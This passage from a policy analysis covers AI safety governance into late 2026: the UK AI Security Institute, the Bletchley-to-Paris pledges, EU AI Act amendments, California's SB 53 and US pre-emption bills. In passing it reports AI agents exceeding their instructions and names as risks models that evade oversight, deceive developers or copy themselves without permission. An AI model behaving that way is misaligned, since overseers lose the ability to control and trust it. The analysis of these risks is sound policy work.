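British ministers had not changed policy in those weeks. The government still wanted to test models before release and had the staff to do it, but could not because a foreign government had asked private companies not to cooperate. A state can therefore fail to keep a promise it still intends to keep if doing so depends on someone it does not control. An AI system considering a British guarantee would have to consider the US government as well as the British one if the hardware or the company holding its weights were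 American.

A British access law would have dealt with Anthropic's first refusal more easily than with the White House's request. Parliament could make access a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company that wanted British customers would probably comply. If the White House objected, the company would have to choose between obeying British law and granting a request from a government that can restrict its exports, though the law would at least give it a reason to refuse the request.

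Campaigners and researchers disagree about who should hold the power to demand access. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into a regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends an independent body at arm's length from ministers, but without regulatory powers, because enforcement would threaten its standing as a trusted technical adviser. That risk is real because engineers may talk less freely to someone who can fine their employer. But the institute lost access in September even though it had no enforcement powers, which weakens the case for relying on trust alone. Parliament could avoid part of the difficulty by giving the power to a separate regulator and leaving the scientists to run the tests.

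### The law that Labour promised

In its June 2024 manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. In that July's King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, the new government undertook to seek appropriate legislation but did not name a bill. It then told a Commons committee that AI-specific legislation was necessary and that it would shortly publish a consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, and Kyle said he would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments mandatory.

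The plans then slipped. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle intended to introduce a more comprehensive AI bill in the next session of Parliament. By autumn 2026 that session had begun, but ministers were using vaguer language. In a letter of 23 September to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, Narayan (2026) wrote of keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, at Imperial College, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", which lets ministers decide that no law is needed yet.

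Byrne's committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, gave its own assessment on 18 November. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that Britain has no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The MPs, from three parties, identified ten gaps. The government has no statutory power to get access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to stop a dangerous release. The MPs also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

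Ministers do mention the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would explore strengthening the bill against AI risks, including autonomous systems that evade human oversight, and look at how organisations could report near misses. These changes could help a hospital withstand an attack by an AI agent, but they would not require the agent's developer to show anyone the model before release, which was the point of the manifesto promise.

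There are reasonable arguments for delay. Definitions drafted in 2024 might have been out of date by 2026, and a small market that regulates first may lose investment. The Tony Blair Institute proposes to solve the first problem with a narrow bill that leaves thresholds and testing methods to later rules. Ministers could openly defend putting investment first as a political choice, but they have neither kept the promise nor withdrawn it.

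Labour has failed to deliver its manifesto promise, but the failure is hard to date because the party has never announced that it was abandoning the promise. Opponents have therefore had no signed revocation to contest, and nobody can sue because British courts do not enforce manifestos.

### The institute under Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and raised AI to Cabinet level, a decision welcomed by the Institute of Directors (2026), a business lobby. Narayan now attends Cabinet. Burnham also reorganised the departments, and official pages differ on where the institute belongs. Its website still places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, but Narayan, who speaks for it in Parliament, works in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Cabinet Office has issued most of the recent announcements about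 the institute, so in practice it appears to answer to ministers there.

The confusion makes the institute harder to scrutinise. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. A statutory body would normally have a named minister and a duty to report to Parliament.

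Narayan made his written statement (HCWS314) on the same day. It followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the institute had all reported AI agents going beyond their instructions. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. He judged that existing good security practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented the summer's incidents. If so, ministers could concentrate on getting organisations to follow advice they already had. But Narayan accepted that AI might advance faster than the techniques for controlling it, and he proposed no new legal power for that case.

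That month Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, stepped back for personal reasons from her full-time jobs as its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

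On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI systems that help to build their successors. Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day, and Byrne published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors reported evidence that AI companies were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. They believed, while "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. According to Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026), they also told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the institute as saying that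 current safety methods have "significant limitations".

Twenty-one months after the institute dropped "safety" from its name, its directors warned the prime minister about misaligned AI, and he had the warning published the day after it was written. This is good evidence for Kyle's claim that the institute's work would not change, at least on loss of control.

Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and told MPs that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside the companies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) adds that he had asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. All of this still depends on the companies agreeing.

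### Why it kept more than the US institute

The two governments renamed their institutes within four months of each other, and both dropped bias and adopted the language of national security. But Kyle kept loss of control in the British institute's remit, while Lutnick left autonomy off the American list. White House officials also reportedly told American testers to stop publishing in June 2026, an instruction the British government never gave its own testers. One likely reason for these differences is that Labour had no quarrel with Sunak, the British institute's founder. Burnham publicly gave him credit for setting it up, whereas Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy. Money probably helped too, since a larger staff can produce work that ministers want to show off. The most durable reason may be that Britain has few other ways to influence the leading AI companies, most of which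 are American. The institute gives British ministers a hearing with those companies and with other governments, so even a prime minister with little interest in AI safety would have a reason to keep it.

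## International AI safety pledges from Bletchley to Paris

Governments made joint pledges on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, and in Paris in November 2026. None of the pledges was legally binding. The United States and the United Kingdom backed the first two sets but, after both had changed government, declined to sign the final statement of an earlier Paris summit, in February 2025. Neither formally withdrew from its earlier pledges. The network of testing institutes that grew out of the pledges still meets. In Seoul, the governments planned to work out when a model's risks become severe, but they have never agreed on this.

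| Text | Governments | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs | No | No | Yes |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 9 by 10 November | No | Yes | No |

### What governments undertook at Bletchley and Seoul

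In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were concerned about deliberate misuse and about misaligned AI, which they described as "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent".

The Bletchley Declaration committed governments to little specific action. In it, they "affirm" that developers have a strong responsibility for safety and "encourage" them to be open about how they measure dangerous capabilities. The firmest verb is "resolve", which governments used for working together, supporting an international research network and keeping up a dialogue. Each country would write its own policies, and all of them accepted that these might differ. A government could therefore comply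 with the declaration while doing almost nothing about AI at home, which probably helped to get China and the United States to endorse the same text.

The Seoul summit produced three documents. Ten countries and the EU signed the first, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024), in which leaders called for more cooperation. The second, an annex titled *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024), led to the network of institutes. Ministers from a larger group of countries, which did not include China, issued the third the next day.

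The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains the most specific plan in any of these documents. In it, ministers said they would work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that could help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, and one that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Shared thresholds would have given governments a common point at which to act, and outsiders could have seen when a government failed to do so.

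The ministers also set a date, the Paris summit less than nine months away. But they said only that they "plan to collaborate", "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, overstated this by announcing that nations had "signed up to developing proposals".

### The refusals in Paris

France and India hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. CSIS says the two governments that refused had very different reasons.

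Vice President JD Vance presented the American position, warning the summit that "excessive regulation" could stifle a growing industry (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). He was criticising the EU's rules in particular, according to Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025). This position matched Trump's January order on AI.

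Britain had nearly the opposite complaint, that the main statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security. The government spokesperson who made it, quoted in Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, also said Britain agreed with much of the text and had signed other summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Asked whether Britain was following the United States, Starmer's spokesperson said they were not aware of the American position. A separate government source denied that Britain was trying to please Washington.

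The denial is not conclusive, because a government can guess what an ally wants without asking. Three days later, Kyle removed "safety" from the UK institute's name. But Britain's later conduct is consistent with the reason it gave. In 2026 it signed the Paris Call, which deals directly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, while the United States again did not sign. This is only moderate evidence about Starmer's motives in 2025, because Burnham was prime minister when Britain signed.

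Refusing to sign the Paris summit statement also did not break earlier pledges, such as those made at Bletchley, because the statement largely emphasized digital divides and the UN's development goals (Office of the Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). The fate of the thresholds and the network is better evidence of whether governments kept those pledges.

### What became of the thresholds

The ministers in Seoul had looked forward to the final version of the International AI Safety Report and to proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit. Bengio's team published the report in January 2025, but the summit ended without any agreed thresholds.

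Governments came closest to setting a threshold for severe risk in November 2024, when the network of institutes agreed that a good risk assessment should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, multistakeholder, iterative and reproducible. These are sensible criteria for assessing a model, but they do not set the level of risk at which a government should intervene. Companies had separately promised in Seoul to set thresholds for their own models, which in practice left developers to define "severe".

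By November 2026, two and a half years after the Seoul summit, there was still no common definition. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) found no shared risk limits in that agreement either.

Trump's return cannot fully explain the failure to deliver the threshold proposals. France, which hosted the summit where they were due, had the same president, Emmanuel Macron, throughout. The task was also hard, because the ministers had acknowledged in Seoul that they needed more data on some of the risks, and a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure it. Still, the governments could have published a provisional list and revised it later, and the cautious wording of their pledge meant that none of them had to explain why they had not.

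### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, two weeks after Trump won the election. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the US institute as the first chair. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) set four priorities: research, testing, guidance and including more countries. The text on each begins with "We plan" and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

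Governments and charities also promised money for research on AI-generated content. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* gives a total of more than $11 million, including $3.8 million from USAID, the American foreign aid agency, for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The Trump administration had dismantled the agency before that year ended, so it is doubtful that all of this money arrived.

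The network ran three joint tests in its first year:

| Date | Subject | Led by | United States listed as taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Yes |
| February 2025 | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | No |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom | No |

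For the first test, the institutes used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which gave them a practical reason to agree on methods.

The other nine members carried out the second and third tests, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) and the AI Security Institute. The Americans had not left the network, however. According to the Australian Department of Industry (2025), they attended the network's meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, a month after Lutnick gave the US institute its new mission.

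In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have made it easier for the United States to stay, since the Trump administration had dropped "safety" from the name of the US institute. Britain became the network's coordinator.

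The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and finished its first guidance document. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AISI, describes the guidance, which advises independent evaluators on choosing tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show the most it can do. The guidance builds on an earlier NIST document, so American work still contributes to the network, and the United States remains a listed member. Alongside the guidance, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can and hold back only sensitive details, such as data on weapons. The US institute had published nothing on new American models since June.

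This work is useful and close to what the mission statement described, though it is narrower than the pledges that led to it. Better measurement would help a government apply a threshold, but the network cannot set one for its members or make them act when a model crosses it.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies adopted a new declaration at a meeting Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace, which about 50 people joined by video. Most of the signatories are companies or smaller AI powers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although Stanciuc reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

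The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and says the text remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. Only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) says Burnham joined the meeting but does not mention a declaration.

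The terms are firmer than Bletchley's, with "commit" where governments had earlier used "encourage":

- Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use.
- The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format.
- Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.
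- All of them commit to share information about serious incidents and to set up early warning systems.

Qualifications weaken several of these promises. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadlines. The French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacks teeth. That criticism is fair about enforcement, though the pledges on shutdown and disclosure are specific enough for outsiders to check.

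The United States still signs some joint declarations. A week later, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reported that American officials had signed a text with nine other countries, including Britain, Japan and India, on preventing the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. The administration was willing to make pledges that protect the country's lead in AI, but not to sign the pledge that asked American companies to disclose risks.

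### Calls for a global framework

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press governments during the remaining eleven months.

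Burnham made a similar proposal a week later. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants the group's members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office lists four aims: that AI does what people want and people can step in when it goes wrong, that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check developers' work, and that the public can be confident AI is a force for good. The UK institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Unlike the Paris Call's signatories, the G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there would cover most of the leading developers but be harder to get.

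The plan also affects Labour's unfulfilled promise of a British AI law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home. Common rules would spare companies from following several different sets, and Britain would not have to regulate alone. But waiting for an agreement lets a foreign government delay the British law by rejecting the compact. If ministers passed a law first, they could still amend it to fit a later agreement.

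### Whether pledges to other states last longer

The international pledges have lasted better than domestic ones if judged only by formal revocation. Trump revoked Biden's executive order within hours of taking office, while the Bletchley Declaration still stands after three years. But the declaration did not require Trump to do anything, so he had little reason to withdraw from it, and its survival is weak evidence that it restrained him.

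Governments that stepped back from the pledges faced few consequences. Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) argues that Britain had damaged its standing, and the law firm Pinsent Masons saw a risk to the country's leading role in AI cooperation. Yet ten months later, Britain was coordinating the network. The United States skipped two joint tests and remained a member. None of the texts included penalties, and other governments had reason not to create any, because most of the leading developers are American and foreign testers need their cooperation.

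The pledges had one advantage over a single government's promise because the other parties could carry on if one stopped. Joint testing survived because nine members could run a test without the tenth. Common thresholds needed broad agreement and never appeared. Access to unreleased American models depended on the United States as well as on the companies, as Britain learned in September 2026 when the White House asked companies to withhold them.

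If several governments jointly guaranteed a payment to an AI system, the chance of payment would depend on whether any one of them could pay the full amount alone or all of them had to approve it. Suppose three governments each have a 70 per cent chance of still honouring the guarantee when payment falls due, and their decisions are independent. If any one can pay alone, the chance of payment is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97 per cent. If all three must approve, it is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, which is worse than relying on one government. In practice, governments' decisions are not independent, since an election in one country can change what its allies are willing to do, so the 97 per cent figure is too high.

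## Safety duties written into statute: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and bills in Congress

Statutes on AI safety have so far held up better than executive orders. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, postponing the duties on high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but leaving the duties on the most capable models unchanged. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and is still in force, although Trump and members of Congress have repeatedly tried to displace state AI laws. Since 2024, Congress has considered bills to give the US institute a legal basis, but it had not passed one by early December 2026.

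### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024) applies directly in all 27 member states, so a newly elected national government cannot repeal it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages.

Some of the duties apply to providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers must document how the model works, inform companies that build products on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Their providers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published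 a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply. The code lists loss of control among the risks to assess, so the duties cover misaligned AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act also sets duties for high-risk systems, a category based on how the AI is used. It includes software that sorts CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, a provider must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

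| Duty | Original start | Start after the July 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with new bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
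| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

### The "digital omnibus" of 2025 and 2026

The Commission proposed the changes on 19 November 2025 in a "digital omnibus", a package amending several digital laws. Euronews (2025) reported that day that delaying the high-risk duties could have a major concrete effect. Ursula von der Leyen was the Commission's president both then and in 2021, when it proposed the original Act, so the reversal did not follow a change of leader.

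The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, states in its recitals that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory bodies. This is a good reason for some delay, because a company cannot easily show that it meets an unfinished standard. But governments caused part of the lateness themselves. When a legislature makes a duty depend on later technical work, the people responsible for that work can postpone the duty by falling behind, whether or not they mean to.

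Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have to approve the same text. In the Council this normally takes at least 55 per cent of the member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The amendment went through these steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission makes its proposal |
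| 26 March 2026 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position, 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions |
| 7 May | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reach a provisional deal |
| 13 May | Member states' ambassadors approve the deal |
| 2 June | Two parliamentary committees approve it, 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions |
| 16 June | The full Parliament approves it, 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 29 June | Legislators adopt the final text |
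| 27 July | The amendment enters into force |

Votes against stayed below 10 per cent in both plenary votes, but abstentions rose from 4 to 27 per cent. The March figures come from PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* and the June plenary figures from Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The process took 250 days and gave opponents of particular changes several chances to resist them, whereas Trump ended Executive Order 14110 with one signature on a list of 78 items. The Commission's version made the start of the high-risk duties depend partly on its later decision that the standards were ready. Members of Parliament insisted on fixed dates, which gave companies more certainty and ended the Commission's control over the timing. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, legislators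 also rejected a proposal to stop registering systems whose providers had judged them exempt from the high-risk category. They restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data to look for bias.

Parliament and the Council also made the Act stricter in one respect. After a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok, they banned AI systems that create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A president can revoke an executive order without bargaining with anyone, so nobody can demand a concession like this in return.

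The Act's dates also favored the duties' supporters. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree by 2 August 2026, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have applied in full. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026) describes meeting that deadline as a priority, and legislators met it six days early. The American reporting rule of 2024, by contrast, would never take effect if officials did nothing.

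### What the amendment weakened and what it left

Besides postponing the high-risk duties, legislators permanently weakened parts of the Act. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now only have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding. Some concessions for small companies now also cover slightly larger ones. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient will usually fall outside the high-risk rules. Most AI in industrial machinery now comes under a separate machinery law, to which the Commission must add health and safety requirements for AI.

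By early December 2026, the bans, the duties on general-purpose models and the Commission's power to enforce them had all taken effect. Providers of new systems had to tell people when they were talking to a chatbot, and the grace period for labelling content from older systems had just ended. The Commission's AI Office had also gained sole responsibility for supervising most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Act was therefore stronger than a year earlier on the risks that concerned governments at Bletchley, such as weapons and loss of control. Job applicants rejected by an unfair algorithm were worse off, because the protection due in August 2026 had been postponed by sixteen months.

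This comparison makes statutes look somewhat more durable than they are. The Commission was asking for a delay, and nobody was close to repealing the Act, so the case doesn't show how well the Act would hold up against a determined opponent. It also shows that a large majority can change a major law in about eight months, so a statute protects best against a single leader or a narrow majority. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls these the first formal amendments to the Act, and they came before some of its main duties had applied. Because of the delay, companies that had paid to be ready by August 2026 could have waited.

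### What SB 53 requires in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm before training large models. SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose what they do.

The law applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies have to:

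- publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, including a summary of their risk assessments;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

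SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example if a model evades its developer's control. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count as a critical safety incident if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

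SB 53 restored part of what Trump had removed from federal policy eight months earlier, using the same computing threshold as Biden's order. It is harder to reverse than the order was, because the governor who succeeds Newsom in January 2027 cannot repeal it without the state legislature.

A future attorney general could still weaken SB 53 by not enforcing it. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a leading AI company. The current attorney general, Rob Bonta, seems willing to go to court. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), he sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

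### Federal attempts to displace state laws

Congress poses the more serious threat to SB 53. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject. Lawyers call this pre-emption. Congress could therefore end SB 53's duties even if California's legislature still supported them. The EU AI Act faces no equivalent threat, because no legislature above the EU can override it.

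There are reasonable arguments for federal pre-emption of state AI laws. A developer trains a model once for the whole country, so conflicting state rules could be expensive to follow, and the strictest large state could in effect set national policy. States also lack the federal government's classified knowledge. But states have passed frontier safety laws and Congress has not, so pre-emption would leave a gap unless Congress also enacted duties strong enough to replace the state ones.

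Republicans in Congress first tried to pre-empt state AI laws while offering little federal law to replace them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. Late that year Republican leaders tried to add a similar block to the annual defence bill, then gave up. According to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in". By then it had become a $150 million lobbying fight. Americans for Responsible Innovation was a leading defender of state laws, which it expected could pass much faster than federal ones.

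Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order in December 2025. Because an executive order cannot override a state statute, he instead told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, the commerce secretary to identify burdensome ones, and agencies to consider withholding some federal grants from the states that had them. The White House justified the order as protection from an "inconsistent and costly compliance regime". Trump also used the order to request a proposed federal law, and in March 2026 he published a framework for national legislation.

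The order left SB 53 in force, because a lawsuit against the law would need a legal basis other than the order. One possible argument is that a state law places too great a burden on trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although most of the affected farms were in other states. The threat to grants could still influence a state that had not yet passed a law, since its legislators would have to weigh the money against the proposed policy.

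In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years and moved the matters covered by the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws to the federal level. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could displace all three laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the rules on frontier models were the most important part of the draft for many developers.

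Supporters of more AI regulation disagreed about the draft. The Institute for Law & AI called it the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI, but opposed passing it as written. It wanted narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Obernolte and Trahan moved in that direction when they introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the bill as built on audits and transparency reports. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes audits of AI companies, praised its "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party but no action after the House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

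Senate negotiators had a draft of their own by September. It would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A Californian who wanted strong safety rules might be better off if this draft passed, even though it would displace SB 53.

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), an article in Lawfare, predicts that the November elections, which gave Democrats both chambers, will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. Trump could veto a bill from the new Congress, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. For now, SB 53's survival depends partly on this deadlock, so companies and whistleblowers that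 rely on state law have to follow federal as well as state politics.

### Bills to put the US institute into law

Members of Congress have tried since 2024 to give the US institute a legal basis, with support from both parties.

| Bill | What it would have done | Fate by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 (Senate) | Put the AI Safety Institute into law | A committee approved it in July 2024; it lapsed in January 2025 |
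| AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024 (House) | Authorised a similar centre to evaluate AI systems | A committee approved it in 2024; it lapsed in January 2025 |
| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | Put CAISI into law | Not passed; the Great American AI Act draft borrowed its text |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Put CAISI into law, among much else | Obernolte and Trahan turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act |
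| Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI (House, 2026) | Put CAISI into law | A committee advanced it in June 2026; not passed |

None of these failures required a vote against the institute. Congress has little time for floor votes, and a bill with friendly sponsors but no urgent deadline can easily miss its chance for one. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers in September. Adding the institute's bill to a larger package might have improved its chances, but it also tied an uncontroversial office to the dispute over pre-emption.

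A statute would have made the institute harder to abolish, because no commerce secretary could have closed it alone. It would have protected the institute's name less. In September 2025, Trump had the Defense Department start using the title "Department of War", although its statutory name had not changed.

The bill's other effects would have depended on its wording. If Congress had required tests of system autonomy, Lutnick could not lawfully have ordered the staff to drop them. A duty to publish findings would have given the staff legal grounds to refuse the officials who reportedly told them to stop in June 2026. But according to DLA Piper, the text in the Great American AI Act would have let the commerce secretary appoint the director. The administration could therefore still have chosen a director who agreed with the White House and who lawfully gave autonomy very little staff time.

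Congress did pass one relevant statute, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defence bill passed over Trump's veto. It told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which NIST published in 2023. As the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) notes, Trump's 2025 plan recommended removing references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from that framework. As with the budget office's guidance on AI, the statute protected the framework's existence but not its contents. The Act also authorised money for NIST's AI work only up to the 2025 fiscal year, and by January 2026 the committee was considering how to renew it.

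### How long statutory programmes survive

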